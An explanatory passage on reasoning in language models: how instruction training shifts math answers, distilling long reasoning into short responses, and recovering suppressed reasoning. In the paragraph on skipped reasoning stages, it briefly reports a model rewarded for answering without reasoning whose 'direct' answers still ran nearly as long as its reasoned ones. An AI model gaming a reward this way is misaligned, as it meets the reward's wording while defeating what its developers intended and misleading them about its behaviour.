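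Instruction training also led the model to start its responses to mathematics problems with the answer, whereas the base model had often started with a step-by-step derivation. When the trained model was made to start the way the base model would, it was more likely to find a correct solution in 32 attempts, so training had not removed its ability to solve the problems.

Training on a wide variety of instructions led to more direct answers, while training on one fixed criterion led to more deliberation. This is evidence against the hypothesis that changing objectives favor search. The kind of task is a likely reason, because a derivation helps with mathematics but seldom with an instruction such as avoiding commas. Each version of the training was also run only once, so the result is far from a general rule.

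### Distilling long reasoning into short answers

If similar problems keep coming up, developers can train the results of reasoning into the weights, much as context distillation does with a prompt. A copy of the model learns to give the same final responses without the reasoning. If $x$ is a question, $c$ the reasoning and $r$ the response, training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,r)\sim p_{\text{long}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\big].$$

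The reasoning $c$ helps to produce $r$, but the copy never learns to write it. (Models with "distill" in their names, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, usually learned the opposite, to write long reasoning like a larger model's.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token response. Producing 50,000 examples and training the model to give the responses without the reasoning takes about as much computation as generating 310 million tokens. The distilled model then saves 5,000 tokens per question, so the savings match the computation used for distillation after 62,000 questions. The distilled model also answers sooner, but *HyperThink* (2026) notes that it loses its scratchpad.

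Skipping a separate reasoning stage can save less computation than it appears to, because the model may reason in its response instead. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, still wrote an average of 4,677 tokens on a set of competition problems, compared with 1,729 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes a model that earned extra reward for correct answers without reasoning. Its supposedly direct answers averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its answers with reasoning.

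A distilled copy also has no fallback when a question is unlike those it trained on. Related experiments suggest how this can happen. When *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on chemistry questions with the reasoning left out, the model's chemistry score rose, but it rapidly stopped producing valid reasoning. Wei and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a model to imitate one that had learned to follow instructions and favored direct answers. The copy's mathematics score fell from 34.3% to 8.8%. Imitating an earlier version of the teacher instead raised the score slightly, so the loss depends on how the teacher has changed.

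The lost reasoning may be easy to recover. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a reasoning model whose accuracy had dropped to 59.3% after later instruction training. A single update on worked solutions brought it back to 84.7%, so the instruction training had mostly suppressed the reasoning rather than erased it.

Developers can also keep both modes in one model. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to backtrack and then to give quick answers based on what its searches found. *TACLer* (2026) trains a model with and without reasoning at the same time and argues that the short answers benefit from the long ones. Such a model can answer familiar questions directly and keep its slower reasoning for unfamiliar ones, if it can distinguish between them.
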